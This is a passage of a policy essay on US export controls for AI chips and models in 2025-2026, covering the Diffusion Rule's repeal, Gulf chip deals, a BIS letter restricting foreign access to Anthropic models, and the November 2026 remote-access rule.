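That took another 18 months. BIS submitted a draft for White House review on February 26, 2026, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reported that the draft would have required American approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world. The Commerce Department withdrew it on March 13 without giving a reason. Freifeld's *US Commerce Department withdraws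 planned rule on AI chip exports* (2026) called the withdrawal the administration's "latest backpedaling".

In response to a request from Senator Warren, GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (May 2026) concluded that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect. It also concluded that the policy of not enforcing the Diffusion Rule was itself a rule, which Commerce had to submit to Congress before it could take effect. GAO could not force BIS to enforce anything. But the law firm Pillsbury warned exporters that the government has five years to pursue violations, so companies that had relied on the announcement still faced some legal risk.

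The announcement also caused confusion about an older rule. Since November 2023, exporters had needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in China or another embargoed country, even if the company receiving the chips was elsewhere. For the most powerful chips, the Diffusion Rule folded this requirement into a new worldwide one. When BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, exporters wondered whether the older one still applied. On May 31, 2026, BIS said that the older requirement still applied in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*.

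Nvidia's best chips may therefore have been going to Chinese subsidiaries in places like Malaysia for almost a year, though the number is unclear, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* (2026). Trump officials dispute that there was ever a gap, Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported. Tech Times put the possible gap at 18 months, which is too long, because BIS announced its policy of non-enforcement only in May 2025. BIS has a reasonable argument that it had dropped only the new requirements. But its 2025 announcement made no exception for Chinese-owned buyers, and exporters could easily have read it as dropping the older requirements too. The guidance let "bona fide" data-centre operators keep using the chips they had, but BIS did not define the term, as Rosenbaum and Levitt pointed out in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding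 License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

BIS formally repealed the Diffusion Rule on November 19, 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), noting that it had never enforced the rule. The repeal removed the worldwide licence requirement and the control on model weights. BIS kept a few provisions, including an exception for chip manufacturing, and restored the country licence requirements that had applied before 2025, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

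It now also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter files reports. The Malaysian company in the example would therefore need a licence but would no longer face a national cap. The other main part of the new rule restricts sales to data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies.

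### Sacks's argument for selling to the Gulf

In his 2025 CSIS column on over-controlling, Reinsch noted that most of the buyers in the Saudi and Emirati deals were American companies operating in the two countries. The deals involved far more chips than the Diffusion Rule would have allowed. Saudi Arabia and the UAE would have had a combined basic allowance of about 100,000 H100s, and under the 7 per cent limit an American company would have needed more than 14 million chips worldwide to put a million in the UAE.

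The push for the deals seems to have come from David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. As Reinsch reconstructs his argument, other countries will buy AI chips from someone, and if the United States discourages them, they will turn to China and America will lose its lead in AI. On this view, the United States should encourage friendly countries to build on American chips. This is the reasoning behind "flooding the zone", which Reinsch likened to the old case for encryption exports.

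He called it "the right policy" but thought the administration was applying it to the wrong countries. He wrote that people who enforce export controls regard Saudi Arabia and the UAE as "notorious sieves", from which American technology is likely to reach Russia or China through a string of intermediaries. Both governments want good relations with Washington and Beijing. Reinsch accepted that this may be sensible for them, but said it gives the United States little reason to trust them with its chips.

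The comparison with encryption is weaker than Reinsch suggests. Foreign companies were already selling strong encryption in the 1990s. In early 2025, however, Reinsch's colleagues judged that Huawei could not replace Nvidia in the short term, because it was at least one or two generations behind in performance and manufacturing. Buyers without access to American chips would have struggled to find anything nearly as good. By the controllability test Reinsch applied to computers in 1998, AI chips are a better candidate for control than encryption was. This gives the United States more room to choose its customers, which supports Reinsch's case over Sacks's.

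But Sacks has a good reply about the choice of countries, because his argument is strongest for those that might turn to China. Encouraging NATO allies to buy American chips achieves little, since they would mostly do so anyway. Saudi Arabia and the UAE are trying to stay on good terms with both the United States and China, so selling them chips might affect which country's technology they build on. Reinsch distrusts them for the same reason that Sacks wants to sell to them. Choosing between the two views requires comparing the chance of winning these countries over with the chance that their chips end up in China, and Reinsch did not estimate either.

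### Who counts as a trusted partner

Reinsch acknowledged that trust is hard to judge. He thought most NATO allies obviously qualified, but was unsure about Turkey, and wondered how long India's new friendship with the United States would last. The Biden administration had been stricter, leaving Poland, Greece, Portugal and the Baltic states out of the first tier. Reinsch's colleagues inferred that it wanted allies whose own export controls and enforcement matched America's.

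Reinsch's evidence about the Gulf is thin. He relied on the general opinion of enforcement officials and described no case of AI chips leaking from Saudi Arabia or the UAE. The recent cases in Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* are in Southeast Asia, where the Commerce Department put the Singapore firm Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List in November 2026. BIS's new list of countries with a high risk of diversion also omits Saudi Arabia and the UAE, but this is only weak evidence in their favour, because the list adds countries where advanced chips did not previously need a licence, and exports to these two had needed one since 2023. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* noted that the older controls on certain Middle Eastern countries stayed in force after the May 2025 announcement.

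He also did not discuss what safeguards came with the deals, though his verdict depends heavily on them. CSIS's analysts had considered the UAE well placed to win approved status under the Diffusion Rule, which would have required it to meet strict security standards. American ownership of the data centres reduces smuggling more than it reduces remote access. It is much harder to sneak thousands of chips out of a site run by a large American company than to resell a shipment through a front company, but the American company could still rent the chips to Chinese customers.

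BIS now relies heavily on ownership. Its May 2026 guidance treats a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia as Chinese, and its November rule exempts an American company's subsidiary there from the new country licence. For chips going mostly to American companies, it may be more useful to ask who owns each data centre, who runs it and who its customers are than to ask, as Reinsch did, whether Saudi Arabia and the UAE are friends.

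Case-by-case review, which Reinsch recommends, is well suited to those questions. Officials can probably handle the size of the Gulf sales this way, because a single licence can cover thousands of chips and there are few buyers to investigate. Checking what happens after delivery is harder, as it was with computers in the 1990s, because a data centre can serve customers anywhere in the world. Officials also need to be free to refuse a licence, and the reported pressure on BIS staff over the H200 suggests that they may not be, especially when the president has already announced a deal.

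Under case-by-case review, officials could also approve sales that each look safe but together move a large share of the world's computing power to a region that Washington doesn't fully trust. The Diffusion Rule's caps limited the total, but crudely, since they gave the UAE the same basic allowance as Yemen. Setting a different limit for each country and raising it as the country's record improved would fit Reinsch's approach well, but he did not propose this in the column.

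## Controls on AI models and on remote access to chips

Foreign companies can use American AI without importing chips. They can pay to use an American model over the internet, or rent American chips in another country's data centre and run their own models on them. In June 2026 the US government limited foreign access to the best models of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. In November BIS began requiring licences for chips in data centres abroad that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

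### The letter to Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday, June 9, 2026, and it was offline by Friday. Schneider (2026) says in *Emergency Pod* that it was the most powerful model in the world, and that it went offline after BIS sent Anthropic a private "is-informed" letter restricting foreign access. The letter, dated June 12, also covered a second model, Mythos 5. BIS uses such letters to tell a specific company that it needs a licence for a particular export. They take effect without public consultation, and BIS had used one to stop sales of the H20 in 2025.

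Schneider says the apparent triggers were concern about a jailbreak (a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards) and a phone call from Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, which is a major investor in Anthropic.

American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* says the restriction signalled that export controls were spreading from hardware to AI systems themselves. The AI Diffusion Rule would have required a licence to send a model's weights abroad. Here the weights could stay on Anthropic's servers while a foreign customer sent questions and received answers. BIS had long held that letting foreigners use software on an American server without downloading it is not an export, because nothing leaves the country, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The letter is hard to reconcile with that view, and because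 it was private, BIS did not have to explain itself publicly.

A jailbreak is also an odd reason to restrict only foreigners, since it works just as well for an American. Barring foreign users reduces how many people could misuse the model, and may inconvenience a foreign intelligence agency, but most of the people it shuts out are harmless. One complaint that circulated with Schneider's episode was that Canadians could not use the models, while the chips needed to make them could still reach China through loopholes.

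Anthropic has since released a successor, Claude Fable 5.2, so the letter did not keep its best models off the market for long. Reinsch had predicted that the company would probably add enough cyber defences and testing to satisfy the government. That may be what happened, but the government may instead have backed down.

### Reinsch on the Anthropic case

In his CSIS column on the case, Reinsch compares export controls to quicksand and says he has mostly tried to avoid them since leaving government. He leaves the details of the dispute to others and uses it to illustrate the dilemma between controlling too much and controlling too little. His main worry about the letter is that it would send buyers to foreign alternatives.

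He gave no figures on Anthropic's foreign customers, but the worry is probably better founded for AI models than for chips. Replacing Nvidia takes a rival chip, a factory that can make it and a lot of rewritten software. Many companies that use Claude could move to another model in weeks, perhaps to one of China's open models. However, the letter applied to only one company, so many of its customers would presumably have gone to OpenAI or Google, which would not help China. The more lasting damage may be that foreign customers now know Washington can cut them off within days of a product's release.

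Reinsch thinks "uncontrolled, unregulated access to the technology is dangerous", whether or not AI threatens humanity's existence, so he does not conclude that Anthropic should sell to everyone. He also rejects the compromise of allowing access but relying on technical safeguards. He calls the high-tech community's belief that it can always fix the problem a "conceit", and says no fix is permanent or foolproof.

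That is true, but it is a much higher standard than he applies elsewhere. Dismissing safeguards because they might fail is the same mistake he objects to when supporters of a control say something terrible could happen. A safeguard should be judged by how much misuse it prevents and how quickly the company can replace it once someone gets around it. AI companies have an advantage over companies that sell physical goods. Anthropic can change a model on its own servers for every user at once, or cut off a suspicious customer, while Nvidia can't recall a chip from a warehouse in Shenzhen. AI companies lose this advantage if someone publishes or steals the weights.

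### Whether running faster is the answer

After criticizing strict controls, loose controls and technical fixes, Reinsch returns to his marathon metaphor. He argues that tripping the other runner has its limits, so the United States should run faster.

This argument by elimination works only if the other options have been ruled out, and Reinsch has shown only that each is imperfect. A control that delays a rival by two years is still worth something, as is a safeguard that stops most attackers, and the options can be combined. *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (Wessner, 2026) argues for combining targeted restrictions with sustained investment in American innovation, because controls can delay China but can't secure lasting American leadership. This follows from Reinsch's premises better than his own conclusion does. He might well accept it, since he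 has recommended judging licence applications case by case, which only makes sense if some controls are worth having. But he would then need a way to tell which ones, and the advice to innovate doesn't help an official decide whether a Canadian bank may use Fable 5.

Leakage is also a problem, and Reinsch says it can now "make a lot of difference". If China can obtain much of what American companies develop, it also gets some of the benefit of running faster. How well his preferred strategy works therefore depends partly on the controls he is pessimistic about.

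A more serious difficulty is that running faster doesn't address the danger he grants, which is that some people given access to a powerful model will use it to do harm, such as breaking into computer networks. Running faster is a good answer to the fear that China will overtake the United States, but it doesn't stop these people, and a more capable American model makes them more dangerous unless its safeguards also improve.

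A lead could help indirectly. A company that is well ahead can test a model for longer before releasing it and still stay ahead, and better models may let defenders find and repair weaknesses before attackers exploit them. These are reasonable arguments, but Reinsch doesn't make them, and they depend on companies choosing to use their lead this way and on the sort of technical fixes he has just dismissed. His advice is best read as advice about competition with China. The column offers no policy on the danger of the models themselves, and he more or less admits this when he says there may be no "right" answer.

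### The remote-access rule

The November rule dealt with a much older gap. In 2009 BIS issued an opinion that providing computing power over a network is not subject to export rules, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. A Chinese company that could not import Nvidia's best chips could therefore rent them in, say, Malaysia, without anyone breaking the law. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, estimated from reported use that such rentals increased China's access to computing power in 2026 by at least 60 per cent (IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*).

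Export Law Blog's *BIS Considers Imposing Export Controls on Remote Access*, written before the rule came out, called this a long-standing policy rather than a loophole. It added that the Export Control Reform Act gives BIS power over the export, re-export and transfer of goods, software and technology, which doesn't obviously include renting out a computer. The House of Representatives tried to remove the doubt in January 2026 by voting 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). The bill would give BIS explicit authority over cloud services.

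BIS regulated the chips instead. Anyone who sends advanced chips to a data centre in any country now needs a licence if they know the data centre will provide "a significant volume of computing power" to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS also requires chip exporters and data centres to investigate who owns and controls their customers, so they can't avoid the rule by not asking.

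The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. That equals about 760 H100s, less than half of what a buyer could have obtained without a licence under the Diffusion Rule. A cluster of that size is too slow to be used for training a leading model. At typical efficiency, it would take about ten years to do the 10²⁶ calculations at which the Diffusion Rule would have controlled a model's weights.

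Morrison Foerster explained that data centres count as one only if they share work over a network. A Chinese company might therefore rent smaller amounts of computing power from several separate operators. This would be little use for training a large model, because the chips need to exchange data constantly. It would work much better for running a finished model, since different sites can answer different customers. BIS wants to restrict both uses, but the threshold will probably do more to limit training.

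The rule also applies after the chips have arrived. If a data centre then starts renting to Chinese companies, its operator needs a licence, even if the operator had nothing to do with the original export. Data centres that were already renting to them have 90 days from November 19, 2026 to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". That is milder than a threat of fines, perhaps because BIS is less sure of its power over chips it has already allowed to be exported. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier deployments "contestable". But the threat may be enough, because a data centre that can't buy the next generation of chips will soon lose customers.

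### Exemptions and discretion

BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products that a social media company or online shop shows its users. It said they do not pose the same threat to national security. Tosin Akintola of the libertarian magazine Reason noted that this exempts ByteDance, TikTok's parent company. The exemption covers only this use of the chips, but ByteDance also develops advanced AI models, and the same chips can train those. Someone will have to check what the company runs on them, a problem inspectors also had with exported computers in the 1990s.

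The rule leaves many decisions to officials. BIS will consider licence applications case by case, so it can still approve a data centre with Chinese customers. The commerce secretary can add countries to the list of five with a high risk of diversion after consulting either the secretary of state or the national security adviser. BIS also said it would consider import restrictions and other penalties for countries that tolerate evasion. Wang (2026) wrote in *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole Ahead Of Trump Meeting* that the secretary, Howard Lutnick, had "wide discretion" over which buyers would face more safeguards.

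This discretion is close in principle to what Reinsch recommends, and it avoids the Diffusion Rule's crude caps. But it also makes the rule easy to bargain away. The administration had already approved chip sales to China in return for a share of the money, and it issued this rule two days before President Trump was due to travel to Beijing. If Trump wanted to offer China something, Commerce could grant more licences without changing the rule.

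### Nvidia and Megaspeed

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned four days before the rule came out. He had acknowledged an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that buys from Nvidia, according to Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026), which cited The Hill. McQue (2026) reported for NPR in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* that Megaspeed is suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American AI chips. Such rentals were generally legal at the time, so they would not by themselves show that Megaspeed had broken the law. Nvidia reinstated Huang on November 23. Huang has said the company complied with export controls, and a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

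The affair set off a fight over who was to blame. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed the Commerce Department for the lack of controls on advanced chips. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, told Lutnick that America could not keep its lead in AI if the responsible agency "fails to enforce its own controls" (Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Tells Lutnick* (2026)). The rule's announcement was also a rebuke to Commerce, because BIS normally writes its own rules but described this one as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council (Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026)).

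The scandal probably explains the rule's timing better than its contents. The House had voted to close the gap ten months earlier, and Wiley called the rule "long-awaited". The government might have settled the legal status of existing data centres first if it had been in less of a hurry.

### Whether the rule will work

On November 23, The Trade Guys, the podcast on which Reinsch appears with Scott Miller, released an episode whose title lists the remote-access controls before Trump's Asian summits and trade with Canada. Reinsch's column "Loopholes Are for Exporters, Not Just Taxpayers" appeared the next day, according to CSIS. His earlier column on Anthropic had raised leakage, which is a reason to close the gap, and the possibility that customers may look elsewhere, which is a reason to hesitate.

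Supporters of tighter controls give the first reason much more weight. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the rule as "an important step" against loopholes that China had been exploiting for years (House Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced*, 2026). Derek Scissors and Audrye Wong of the American Enterprise Institute were less satisfied. A week after the rule came out, they wrote in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* (2026) that Washington could not claim to want to win the AI race while "knowingly and aggressively protecting loopholes". A law would have a clear advantage over the rule because a commerce secretary could not undo a law before a summit.

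Akintola doubts that more licensing will help, because export controls on advanced chips have "largely failed" to stop companies from moving them to banned markets through third countries. This is a fair criticism of controls on shipments, but it applies less to remote access. Smugglers were already breaking the law, so another rule won't deter them much. The companies renting chips to Chinese customers were mostly obeying the law, so many of them will probably stop or apply for a licence now that it has changed. A large data centre is also harder to hide than a crate of chips, and it needs a steady supply of new chips. Renting at this scale is therefore one of the easier things to control by the test Reinsch used for computers in 1998.

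Some Chinese customers will try to get round the rule through front companies, and data centres will not catch all of them. Others may do what Reinsch fears and switch to Huawei's chips, which would give Huawei more revenue to improve them. But Huawei can't yet make enough good chips to replace all those that Chinese companies rent abroad, and the Chinese government was telling these companies to buy from Huawei long before BIS issued the rule.
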